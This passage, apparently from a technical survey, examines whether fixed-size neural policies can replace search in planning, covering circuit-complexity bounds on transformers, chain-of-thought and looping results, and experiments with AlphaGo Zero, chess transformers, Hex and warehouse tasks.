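If $r$ is random, the inputs $x + r$ and $x + 2r$ are each random too. A circuit that is wrong on 1 percent of all inputs therefore gives the right value for $g(x)$ with probability at least 98 percent for every $x$, and repeating the calculation with new shifts makes errors rare. This turns a circuit that is right on nearly all inputs into one that is right on all of them, so if the second circuit cannot exist, the first cannot either.

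The hard problems in PSPACE use polynomials of higher degree instead of linear functions. Recovering one value of a polynomial of degree $d$ requires its values at $d + 1$ random inputs, so the method tolerates errors on only about one input in $d$. A "non-negligible" share of states can therefore be small and shrink as the problem grows. These states also belong to an artificial MDP, and nobody has shown that delivery routes or household chores resemble them.

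For problems in NP, the connection between worst-case and average-case hardness is much less clear. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) reports that no one knows whether the existence of NP problems that are hard in the worst case implies the existence of NP problems that are hard on average, and that certain proof techniques cannot settle the question. Jonsson and Bäckström's domain is in NP, so as far as anyone can prove from the same assumption, small policies could handle nearly all of its states.

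*A Theory of Average-Case Compilability in Knowledge Representation* (Chen, 2003) develops a version of compilability for comparing ways of representing knowledge on average instead of in the worst case. Such results depend on a probability distribution over queries. To apply them to a trained policy, one would have to know which queries people will ask and prove that those queries are hard.

### What is certain without assumptions

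All these theorems are conditional because proving them without any assumption would also prove that P differs from PSPACE, which nobody has done. Liberatore proves that if P equals PSPACE, every succinct MDP with a polynomial number of steps has a small optimal policy that may use the history. The policy could compute the best achievable reward after each possible action and pick the action with the highest value.

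Some problems provably take exponential time and so are not in P. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns established in 1965. The proof constructs a program that reads the text of any other program, runs it for a limited but very long time, and returns the opposite answer. No polynomial-time program can match its output on every input.

This theorem has consequences for planning. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalized chess, played on $n \times n$ boards with more pieces on larger boards, is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Therefore, no algorithm can play perfectly on all boards and choose every move in polynomial time. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk showed in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998) that planning with uncertain outcomes is equally hard when the size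 and form of plans are unrestricted.

But these results apply only to a single algorithm that handles all sizes. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem relies on a program having one finite text, which another program can take as input. A circuit family need not have such a text, because its circuit for each $n$ can contain new information. No one has ruled out that all problems solvable in exponential time have polynomial-size circuits, though few theorists believe they do. If they do, generalized chess would have a small, fast policy for each board size, even though no fast algorithm could generate these policies.

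The known lower bounds on circuit size are weak. An algorithm with exponential memory can go through all small circuits for inputs of length $n$ and choose a function that none of them computes. This proves that some problems lie outside P/poly, but none of the planning problems discussed above is known to be one of them. For problems in NP, the best proofs show only that circuits need a small multiple of $n$ gates, or a few thousand gates for 1,000 input bits. Ginsberg's count shows that nearly every function on 1,000 bits needs an astronomical number of gates, but nobody has proved that any specific problem in NP needs even a million at that input length.

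### From a family of problems to one network

Even if all their assumptions are true, the theorems describe how policies grow with $n$ and give no minimum size for any particular $n$. Jonsson and colleagues point out that it makes no sense to ask whether a single universal plan runs in polynomial time, because its input has a fixed size. Ordinary chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, so a table for perfect play exists in principle and the result about $n \times n$ boards does not apply to it.

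We can infer little about a policy's size at a particular $n$ from its growth rate alone. Suppose the smallest policy for some domain needs $n^3 \cdot 2^{n/1000}$ gates. No polynomial bounds this for all $n$, so the domain has no small policies in the technical sense. But at $n = 1000$, the policy has 2 billion gates, only twice $n^3$. At $n = 100{,}000$, the extra factor is $2^{100}$, and no computer could store the policy. The theorems do not determine at what size a given domain becomes impractical. Conversely, a policy with $n^{100}$ gates has polynomial size but is too large to use even at $n = 10$.

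Stronger assumptions give faster growth but leave the same uncertainty. Some theorists conjecture that circuits for 3SAT with $n$ variables need at least $2^{\delta n}$ gates for some constant $\delta > 0$. Since testing a formula takes at most $8n^3 + 2n$ calls of Jonsson and Bäckström's policy, the policy would then need roughly

$$\frac{2^{\delta n}}{8n^3 + 2n}$$

gates. With $n = 200$ and $\delta = 0.5$, this is about $2 \times 10^{22}$. With $\delta = 0.1$, it is less than one gate and excludes nothing. Because the conjecture does not specify $\delta$, it cannot rule out a network with a trillion parameters that handles every formula with 200 variables.

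For a language model that answers in one pass, the weaker assumption that P differs from NP is enough. The model uses the same weights for texts of every length, so it is a single polynomial-time algorithm and must fail on some queries from any NP-hard class of planning problems. The proof again gives no length at which the first wrong answer must occur.

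## Theorems on network depth and on the relative size of policies and models

A network with a fixed number of layers cannot follow the Towers of Hanoi procedure step by step, because the number of sequential steps grows with the number of disks. The proofs about P/poly don't cover this limitation because they restrict only a circuit's size. Restricting its depth as well rules out more problems, and some of the resulting theorems don't rely on unproved assumptions.

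### Why a forward pass is shallow

Most language models are transformers, which split their input into $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each by a vector. In each layer, every position computes weighted averages of the vectors at other positions, an operation called attention, and passes the result through a small network. All positions do this at the same time, so the longest chain of dependent operations grows with the number of layers but not with $n$.

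Complexity theorists model such computations with threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least $k$ of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve.

Networks of constant depth can compute more than one might expect. In the earlier example, computing whether an odd number of 40 features are on took a chain of 39 exclusive-or gates, but 41 threshold gates can do it in two layers. The first 40 gates test whether at least 1, 2, and so on up to 40 features are on. The last gate adds the number of odd-numbered gates that are on to the number of even-numbered gates that are off, and tests whether the total is at least 21. The total is 21 if an odd number of features are on and 20 if an even number are.

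The Hanoi procedure has a similar shortcut. Number the pegs 0, 1 and 2. If the current target is $t$ and the disk stands on peg $p$, the next target is the remainder of $-(t+p)$ after division by 3, whether or not the disk is already on its target. The target for the $k$-th largest disk is therefore

$$t_k \equiv (-1)^{k-1} t_1 + \sum_{j<k} (-1)^{k-j} p_j \pmod 3,$$

where $t_1$ is the goal peg. Threshold circuits can compute this sum for all disks at once by counting, and then select the smallest disk that is not on its target. A procedure that seems to need $n$ steps can thus fit into constant depth.

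Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that TC⁰ is also an upper limit for transformers that answer in one pass. They assume that the network's internal values have at most $c \log n$ bits for some constant $c$. This is enough to point to any position in the input, but not to store the whole input in one vector. The proof replaces each layer with a circuit:

1. An attention weight depends on two vectors, which together have at most $2c\log n$ bits. A table of all possible cases has $n^{2c}$ rows, and a circuit of depth 3 can look up the answer.
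2. Threshold circuits can add up $n$ numbers of this length in constant depth.
3. The small network at each position again receives only a multiple of $\log n$ bits, so another table can replace it.

If addition takes depth $d_\oplus$, a transformer with $d$ layers becomes a circuit of depth $3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)d$, which does not depend on the input length $n$. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than is practical.

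An algorithm with logarithmic memory can write down all these circuits, so the problems the transformer can solve lie in L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. Deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, and the space hierarchy theorem proves that L is smaller than PSPACE. So no such transformer can decide in one pass, for STRIPS problems of every size, whether a plan exists. Unlike the theorems about P/poly, this result depends on no unproven assumption, but it applies only to a transformer that uses the same weights for all problem sizes.

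Much easier planning tasks, such as deciding whether a map contains a route from one place to another, probably lie outside TC⁰ too. *Let Me Think!* (2025) calls it a common conjecture that TC⁰ circuits cannot do this even if every road runs in both directions. Choosing an action can involve the same question. If only one of two one-way doors leads to the part of a maze with the exit, choosing the right door reveals which part is connected to the exit. An ordinary program solves this quickly by exploring the map, so the obstacle is the length of the chain of steps that depend on earlier ones.

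### What chain of thought adds

A language model can lengthen its computation by writing a chain of thought, intermediate text that it reads back before it answers. Each new token requires another forward pass that depends on the earlier tokens. The theoretical gain in computational power depends on how the number of tokens grows with $n$.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) note in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that logarithmically many tokens do not extend a model's power beyond TC⁰, because so few tokens can form only polynomially many texts. A circuit can examine all these texts in parallel and pick the one in which every token is what the model would have written. For example, ten steps with two possible tokens give 1,024 texts.

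Longer chains are much more powerful. Let $\mathrm{CoT}(t)$ be the problems that transformers solve with on the order of $t(n)$ tokens of reasoning, and $\mathrm{TIME}(t)$ the problems that a Turing machine, the standard model of a step-by-step computer, solves in on the order of $t(n)$ steps. For $t(n) \ge n$,

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2),$$

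where the tilde allows extra logarithmic factors. Polynomially many tokens therefore solve exactly the problems in P. Chains of polynomial length still cannot solve NP-hard planning problems unless P equals NP.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that for any reasonable function $r(n) \ge n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some problems are solvable with $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ steps but not with $r(n)$. For example, more problems are solvable with $n^{1.01}$ steps than with $n$. The two inclusions above and the time hierarchy theorem give only a coarser result, that more problems are solvable with $n^9$ steps than with $n$. To sharpen it, Le and colleagues suppose that the same problems are solvable with $n$ and $n^{1.01}$ steps, and append filler symbols to the input. A longer input permits more steps, so the supposed equality extends to $n^{1.02}$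 steps, then $n^{1.03}$, and so on until it contradicts the coarser result.

This theorem does not identify everyday problems that need long chains. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that few lower bounds for specific problems are known. Some apply to networks in which each attention operation reads a single position. These networks need at least on the order of $|E| \log |V|$ steps to decide whether a route exists in a system of one-way roads without loops, where $|E|$ is the number of roads and $|V|$ the number of junctions. They also need at least on the order of $n$ steps to determine whether an odd number of $n$ features are present, which a threshold circuit does in depth 2. These bounds may therefore overstate what ordinary attention needs.

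### Looped layers and logarithmic depth

Running the same block of layers several times also lengthens the computation. Such a looped network is still a fixed-cost policy if the number of repetitions depends only on the input's length. A model that writes a preset number of tokens is also a fixed-cost policy.

Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 work on depth proves that about $\log_2 n$ repetitions are enough to decide whether a route exists between two of $n$ places. The network first marks which places are connected by at most one road. Each repetition then doubles the distance covered:

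$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{there is a } k \text{ with } B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j),$$

where $B_\ell(i,j)$ means that a route of at most $2^\ell$ roads leads from $i$ to $j$. After seven repetitions, the network has covered all routes of up to 128 roads.

An ordinary network can do the same with separate layers in place of repetitions. The construction needs $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 places and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal call the limit of 2.1 billion places practically unbounded. However, the construction also uses $n^3$ padding tokens, which are blank symbols after the input that provide space for parallel work. It needs about 2.1 million of these tokens for 128 places and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example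 of a real model's maximum input length. Only maps with up to 63 places would fit within that length, though a different construction might need less padding.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that fixed-depth transformers with polynomial padding solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. With looping as well, they match the deeper circuits of TC$^d$, which is defined like TC⁰ except that the depth may grow as $(\log n)^d$.

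| Extra computation on inputs of length $n$ | Problems solvable |
|---|---|
| About $\log n$ tokens of chain of thought | at most TC⁰ |
| Polynomially many padding tokens | TC⁰ |
| The same padding and about $(\log n)^d$ loops | TC$^d$ |
| Polynomially many tokens of chain of thought | P |

The classes TC$^d$, taken over all $d$, together make up NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Most theorists believe that NC is smaller than P.

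Deciding what can be made when ingredients never run out is a planning problem in P but probably not in NC. Recipes can form long chains, as when flour and water make dough, and dough and cheese make pizza. The problem is equivalent to Horn satisfiability, one of the hardest problems in P, so looped transformers of logarithmic depth cannot solve it unless NC equals P. But an agent that can act many times can reach the goal with the trivial policy of making anything new until the desired item appears. Each action changes the state that the next forward pass receives, so the actions provide the sequential steps.

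Recurrent layers also add sequential computation, since they process tokens in order and carry a memory from one to the next. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves that a fixed number of attention and recurrent layers, with padding, can solve every problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by logarithmic-depth circuits whose gates have two inputs. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), earlier proofs show that looped transformers can reproduce any deterministic chain-of-thought computation in the same number of iterations.

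Trained networks show a similar advantage for depth. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to keep track of five objects through a series of rearrangements, a basic form of predicting the state after a series of actions. They trained on 100 million sequences and measured the longest prefix that a network tracked with at least 95 percent accuracy. With the width fixed at 512, the number of layers $d$ and this length $n$ approximately satisfied

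$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8.$$

Adding about five layers therefore doubled the length, and the fitted line puts it at roughly 310 steps for 24 layers. With six layers, doubling the width added only about seven steps.

### When the policy is more complex than the world

A planner needs a model of the world that predicts the next state and the reward for each action. In some problems, this model is far simpler than the policy that follows from it. Dong and colleagues (2020) found such a case in which the state is a single number between 0 and 1 and there are two possible actions. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) describes the reward as simple and the transitions as a constant number of straight-line pieces, but the optimal Q-function needs exponentially many pieces.

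A simplified game shows where the complexity comes from. At each step, the state $s$ doubles and loses its integer part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. Before the first step, the player bets on whether the state will be in the left or right half of the interval from 0 to 1 after 30 steps. Each doubling shifts the binary digits of $s$ one place to the left, so the correct bet depends on the 31st digit of the initial state. The graph of the transition rule has two straight pieces, but the correct bet changes more than 2 billion times as the initial state goes from 0 to 1. A simulator can find the correct bet by applying the rule 30 times.

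How large a network must be to compute the state's 31st binary digit depends on its depth and on how it receives the state. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units needs about one unit for each change in the digit. A deep network can imitate the 30 doublings with a few units per layer, except very close to the jumps. If the input lists the binary digits, the network only has to read the 31st. Zhu and colleagues object that the number of linear pieces is not a rigorous measure of complexity and does not apply to more general functions, so they measure circuit size instead.

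Their simplest example is a row of $n$ lights. Each action switches two lights of the player's choice, and the player earns a reward of 1 in every step in which all lights are off. AC⁰ circuits, which have polynomial size, constant depth and only AND, OR and NOT gates, can compute the next state and the reward. Every action preserves whether the number of lit lights is odd or even, so the player can earn a reward only if that number is even. The optimal Q-function therefore depends on whether the number is even, which AC⁰ circuits provably cannot compute.

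This theorem concerns the Q-function, and the optimal policy is much simpler. The policy can switch off the first two lit lights whenever there are at least two. If no lights are on, it can choose the same position twice, which changes nothing. If the number of lit lights is odd, no action can ever earn a reward, so any action is optimal. AC⁰ circuits can compute this policy.

Zhu and colleagues also define a broader family, the majority MDPs. A pointer moves along a row of bits in a fixed order, and the player can either flip the bit at the pointer or move on. The player earns a reward when the bits match a target pattern and the pointer has reached the end. The optimal value depends on how many bits are still wrong, which an AC⁰ circuit cannot count in general. But when flipping is always allowed, the best policy is again simple: flip the current bit if it is wrong, and otherwise move on.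 In the paper's experiments on simulated robot tasks, networks had smaller approximation errors for the dynamics and rewards than for the Q-function. This supports learning a model instead of a Q-function, but not the claim that policies must be large.

A small change to the lights game does make the policy hard. Suppose the player must first declare whether the number of lit lights is odd or even. The game then switches off two lit lights per step until at most one remains, and gives a reward of 1 if the declaration was right. A small constant-depth circuit can still compute every transition, but choosing the first action now requires computing parity, which AC⁰ circuits cannot do. The proof needs no assumption about P and NP. A planner can find the right declaration by simulating the game for both options, which takes about $n/2$ steps each. A threshold circuit can find it without simulating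 the game, so this separation depends on excluding threshold gates.

Search can substitute for a larger policy because a program can use the same model many times. Four actions and 20 steps give $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, possible plans. A depth-first search can go through them while storing only one copy of the model and the current plan. A forward pass uses each gate only once per query, so a circuit that implemented this search directly would need over a trillion copies of the model.

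A policy can use a shortcut instead of copying the search, which can save a lot of computation, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. But in Jonsson and Bäckström's 3SAT domain, no small, fast policy can match a short planner with unlimited time, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

### Domains with general policies

Many planning domains have shortcuts that work for any number of objects. Mao and colleagues (2023) study these shortcuts in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* Relational networks, such as graph neural networks and transformers, apply the same learned functions to all objects and to the relations between them, so the same weights can handle five blocks or fifty.

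Mao and colleagues construct circuits from goal regression, which works backwards from a goal to an action that achieves it, then to that action's preconditions. The size of the circuit depends on whether the planner can achieve these preconditions one after another without keeping track of too many at once. If a network must store a vector for every combination of $k$ objects, it needs $N^k$ vectors for $N$ objects. With 50 objects, that is 2,500 vectors for pairs and 6.25 million for groups of four.

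The proofs divide planning problems into three classes by how the circuit's width and depth grow with the number of objects and the length of the plan. The easiest class needs only limited width and constant depth. In the second class, the depth must grow. For example, to free a block at the bottom of a tower, a network has to find the block at the top. If each layer passes information only between touching blocks, a tower of 30 blocks takes about 30 layers. In the hardest class, there is also no useful limit on the width needed.

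Drexler and colleagues' rule-based policies show how short a general policy can be. Each policy has a few modes and registers that hold objects. In Ferry, where a boat carries cars between places, a register holds the next car to move, and the policy cycles through modes for selecting that car, boarding it, crossing and unloading it. A language model proposes the rules, and software checks them on training tasks and reports failures. A second language model searches for tasks where the policy fails.

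Of the 43 policies that they report for two benchmark collections, 32 never search, including two for Blocksworld that have five rules each. The other 11, which include policies for Sokoban, Freecell and Peg Solitaire, contain special rules that mark where the program may have to try several objects. The Peg Solitaire policy has only five rules, but it marks two choices for every jump because a legal jump can make the remaining puzzle unsolvable.

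The software proves that each policy stops on every task in its domain. It does this by looking for quantities that cannot decrease forever, such as the number of pegs. Its proof that a policy reaches the goal covers only particular training tasks, 360 for one Blocksworld policy. The complete set of policies solved 1,709 of 1,890 separate test tasks, which is good evidence of generalization but does not prove that any one policy solves its whole domain. Some rules also use the length of a shortest path, which a network of fixed depth may be unable to compute in one pass.

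A query can also contain a general policy. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) construct a transformer that reads the description of a TC⁰ circuit and evaluates it on an accompanying input. One set of weights can therefore apply methods it does not store, provided that the prompt contains them and they are shallow enough.

### Assumptions about real networks

The TC⁰ theorem applies to inputs of unlimited length, whereas a deployed model has a maximum input length and numbers of fixed precision. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, prove that what a transformer can compute depends mainly on its precision and depth when it has polynomial padding. Constant precision limits a fixed-depth transformer to AC⁰. Logarithmic precision raises the limit to TC⁰, and adding more precision or width does not raise it further.

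These results require at least about $\log n$ bits per position, so that the network can tell the positions apart. With a million positions, each needs 20 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, so this requirement excludes little in practice.

Many constructions also assume that attention gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions, divided equally among ties. Real transformers give every position some weight. In their work on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal note that a real transformer can approximate this idealized attention for a fixed length, but that the approximation fails on longer inputs. Svete and colleagues obtain the same circuit classes for both kinds of attention, but they let some of the network's settings change with the input length, whereas a deployed model uses the same settings for all lengths.

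Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data* (2025) ties success on graph connectivity to the training data. It cites experiments in which leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs, and others in which transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew. The upper bounds hold regardless of training, but like the earlier worst-case theorems, they rule out only a network that is right on every input.

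The TC⁰ bound assumes that the network does not read its own output. A model that feeds its output back into the next pass, or calls a program that tries out plans, can go beyond TC⁰ even though each forward pass stays within the bound.

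## Experiments that switch search on and off

Experiments can measure how much a policy loses without search on an ordinary chessboard or a particular robot task, which the theorems don't establish. The cleanest ones compare acting directly on a trained network's output with using the same network to guide a search. Most of these searches stop after a preset number of steps, so strictly speaking they also use a fixed amount of computation. But an operator can let a search run longer on a hard query without retraining the network, which is impossible with a single forward pass.

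### One network with and without tree search

The best-known early comparison comes from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The raw network simply plays the most probable move. The full program uses the same network in a Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats three steps:

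1. Start at the current position and follow moves down the tree. In each position $s$, choose the move $a$ with the highest value of
$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$
Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions reached through $a$ so far, $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for $a$, $N$ counts earlier visits, and $c$ is a constant.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and evaluate it with the network.
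3. Use this evaluation to update the averages of all moves on the path.

The second term of the formula directs early visits to moves to which the network assigns high probability, and it shrinks as those visits accumulate. When the search ends, the program plays the move it visited most often.

DeepMind used Elo ratings to compare the network's playing strength with and without search. A lead of $d$ points predicts an average score of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ per game, so a player who is 400 points stronger should score about 91 percent. The raw network reached 3,055 points, slightly less than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185. By this formula, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, though such an extreme figure is an extrapolation. The raw network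 had also already learned from search, since its training targets included the moves that tree search preferred. Search therefore added 2,130 points after training had already amortized as much of the search as it could.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made the same comparison for two chess programs, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero. They tested three versions of each. The policy version plays the most probable move after one forward pass. The value version evaluates the position after every legal move and plays the move with the best evaluation. The full version runs 400 simulations of tree search. The table gives each version's Elo rating in their tournament and the share of 10,000 chess puzzles it solved.

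| Program | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 (56.1%) | 1992 (82.0%) | 2470 (95.6%) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 (88.6%) | 2418 (95.9%) | 2858 (99.6%) |

Search adds 478 points to AlphaZero's value version and 440 to Leela's, so in both cases the network with search should score more than 90 percent against the same network without it. Search also reduces Leela's puzzle failures from about 410 to 40. But Leela's network without search is only 52 points weaker than AlphaZero with search, so a better network can replace a lot of search, at least at this level of play.

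### Chess at grandmaster level without search

Ruoss and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how much of a search algorithm a single network can learn. They trained on evaluations from Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time. They extracted about 530 million distinct positions from 10 million games played on Lichess in February 2023. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion labeled moves and would have taken a single processor 8,864 days, or about 24 years.

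They then trained transformers to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To choose a move, the program uses the network to score each legal move separately and picks the one with the highest score. This is still a fixed-cost policy because the number of legal moves is limited, averaging about 30 per position.

Memorization cannot explain the results, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before, and only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions appear in the training data. The network must have learned something that applies to new positions, but researchers would have to inspect its activity to find out whether it looks ahead within its layers.

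| Player | Tournament Elo | Lichess Elo against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2025 | 2054 | 88.9% |
| 136 million parameters | 2259 | 2156 | 94.5% |
| 270 million parameters | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 2713 | 99.8% |

Against humans, the largest network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess), which is grandmaster level. It almost matched AlphaZero with search on the 10,000 puzzles, which have difficulty ratings from 399 to 2867 and count as solved only if every move is correct. But it failed on about 460 of them, while its teacher, Stockfish, failed on about 20. Stockfish did best at every level of difficulty, followed by Leela and AlphaZero with search, and then the network.

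The network's rating against other programs was almost 600 points lower than against humans. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons. First, humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network more chances to make a mistake. Second, the two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. Third, programs punish tactical mistakes more reliably. Strong human players who reviewed the games found that the network often sacrificed pieces for an attack. They also found that a single tactical blunder decided most of its losses to programs. In one game it captured a pawn with its bishop and then lost a piece to a simple pawn move, which it could have found by looking a few moves ahead.

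Two other weaknesses come from the network's inputs and training targets. The network sees only the current position, so it cannot tell when a move would produce the same position for the third time and allow a draw. It can also fail to finish off a won game. Every forced checkmate was scored as 100 percent in training, whether it takes three moves or ten, so the network may start one winning plan and switch to another on the next move. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them appear to be winning. The reported ratings therefore include some help from search in won positions.

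The smallest network also played Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start. Its rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539. Ratings in different variants are not strictly comparable, but the 515-point drop suggests that much of the network's skill depended on familiar kinds of positions. The experiment did not include a version with search, so it doesn't show how much search would have reduced the loss.

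More parameters and more data improved the results, but Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether further scaling would close the gap to Stockfish. Giving the teacher, Stockfish, 0.5 seconds per move instead of 0.05 to label a smaller data set did not help, and puzzle accuracy went from 84.0 to 83.3 percent. The limit in this experiment was therefore the student's ability to learn from the labels. With the number of parameters held constant, adding layers helped only up to a point. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 percent of the puzzles.

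Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, achieved stronger play with less computation by using a better architecture. They represent each of the 64 squares by one token and learn a separate set of vectors for every pair of squares, so attention can follow diagonals or knight moves. Many ordinary methods of encoding position instead favor nearby tokens. Their largest network has 243 million parameters and was trained on 500 million games that an earlier network had played against itself with search. In a single forward pass it reaches an Elo of 2347, compared with 2299 for the 270-million-parameter network, and uses about 30 times less computation. When it evaluates every legal move, its rating rises to 2385 and it solves 97.6 percent of the puzzles.

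Monroe and Chalmers list 93.5 percent for the older network on these puzzles, while Ruoss and colleagues report 95.4 percent, so small differences in puzzle accuracy between the two studies mean little. The saving in computation is far too large to come from such discrepancies, and it shows that part of the gap between a policy and a search can be due to a poor choice of network. The new network is still well below the 2711 points that Stockfish scored in the earlier tournament.

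### The exchange rate between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training a network needs to replace search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones to connect opposite sides of the board. Hex is convenient because the board can be any size and a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. He then had selected 9×9 versions play with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

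Tenfold more training computation allowed an agent to use about 15 times less computation per move at the same strength. Since $\log_{10} 15 \approx 1.18$, agents of equal strength satisfy roughly

$$C_{\text{test}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18}.$$

The relation holds until the tree has shrunk to a single position, at which point search is off. By this relation, an agent that needs a tree of 512 positions to reach a given level of play could reach it without search after about 200 times more training.

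Jones had expected to need much less computation at test time than in training, and was surprised that one could substitute for the other so easily. He proposes that this is possible because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play over the whole distribution of positions. The absolute amounts fit this explanation. At the upper end of his experiments, increasing training tenfold, from about $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$ operations, saved at most a few hundred network evaluations per move. But Jones did not test the explanation, for example by training on a narrower range of positions to see whether the exchange rate changed.

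The exchange rate also determines when amortization reduces total compute. Suppose training an agent took compute $C$ and all its future moves together will take $R$. Ten times as much training adds $9C$ and saves $\tfrac{14}{15}R$, so it reduces the total only if $R$ is greater than about $9.6C$. A policy that answers billions of similar queries can meet this condition, but for a query that comes up once, search takes much less compute.

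Each row and column added to the board also multiplied the training computation needed for perfect play by about seven. If this continued from 9×9 to 19×19, the computation would grow by a factor of $7^{10}$, or about 280 million. Nobody has tested the exchange rate between training and search at that size, and on a 9×9 board a few hours of training were enough for perfect play. In harder games, training a policy to play well without search may take too much computation to be practical.

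### Performance ceilings

Sometimes more training stops helping. In *Breaking the Performance Ceiling in Reinforcement Learning requires Inference Strategies*, Chalumeau, Rajaonarivonivelomanantsoa and colleagues (2025) chose 17 tasks on which existing methods did poorly. In 13 of them, robots collect and deliver packages in a warehouse without colliding. Two are battles in the video game StarCraft, and two require agents to connect points on a circuit board without crossing each other's paths.

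"Breaking the Performance Ceiling in Reinforcement Learning Requires Inference Strategies" tests search on policies that had been trained until performance stopped improving. On 14 of the 17 tasks, the best policy still scored below 70 percent of the maximum on the paper's scale. The search methods then had 30 seconds per problem, ran 64 attempts in parallel, and kept the best one. The best search method improved on the best single-attempt policy by 45 percent on average. The gains ranged from 9.5 to 126 percent across tasks and were generally larger where the policy alone did worse.

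Repeated attempts can help this much because the simulator scores each attempt exactly. If a policy solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts, at least one of 64 independent attempts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96 percent. Chalumeau and colleagues also tested methods that learn from earlier attempts. One builds a tree of partial solutions, and another continues to train the network on the problem being solved. This extra training did not always beat random sampling, because each update took time that could have gone into more attempts. The most successful method, COMPASS, trains a policy with an extra input that changes its strategy, then searches at runtime for the value of this input that works best on the given problem.

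The average gain of 45 percent does not come from extra computation alone. COMPASS needs an additional training phase. The agents also see only part of their surroundings, so repeated attempts at the same problem can use information that was unavailable to the policy on its first attempt. In a separate test on Craftax, a single-agent survival game, 30 seconds of random sampling from an ordinary policy improved the result by 37 percent without the additional training phase. All these gains require a simulator in which failed attempts have no consequences. A delivery company can use one to plan tomorrow's routes, but a negotiator who gets only one attempt usually has no accurate simulator of the other side.

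### Learning how long to search

Search also has a drawback when the environment keeps changing. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) study games in which time passes while the agent plans. For each game, they trained an AlphaZero-style planner, froze it, and added a small gate network that sets how long to search before each decision. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the search can last one to four frames, with 32 simulations per frame. During the search, the agent plays moves directly from the planner's policy network. In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board stays the same during the search, but searching uses up the player's clock.

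| Game | Best fixed search time | Learned search time |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man (score) | 2149 | 2370 |
| Tetris (score) | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake (score) | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex (average result) | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go (average result) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the first three games, every agent ran 32 simulations per frame on average, whatever search times it chose. The gain therefore came from using the same amount of computation at better moments. In Tetris, the gate rarely chose the shortest search except on nearly empty boards, where many placements are acceptable, and it searched longer on crowded ones. The best fixed search time was three frames, but the gate never chose it, selecting either a quick reaction or a longer search instead. In Pac-Man, it reacted quickly when a ghost was near and searched longest when the ghosts were far away.

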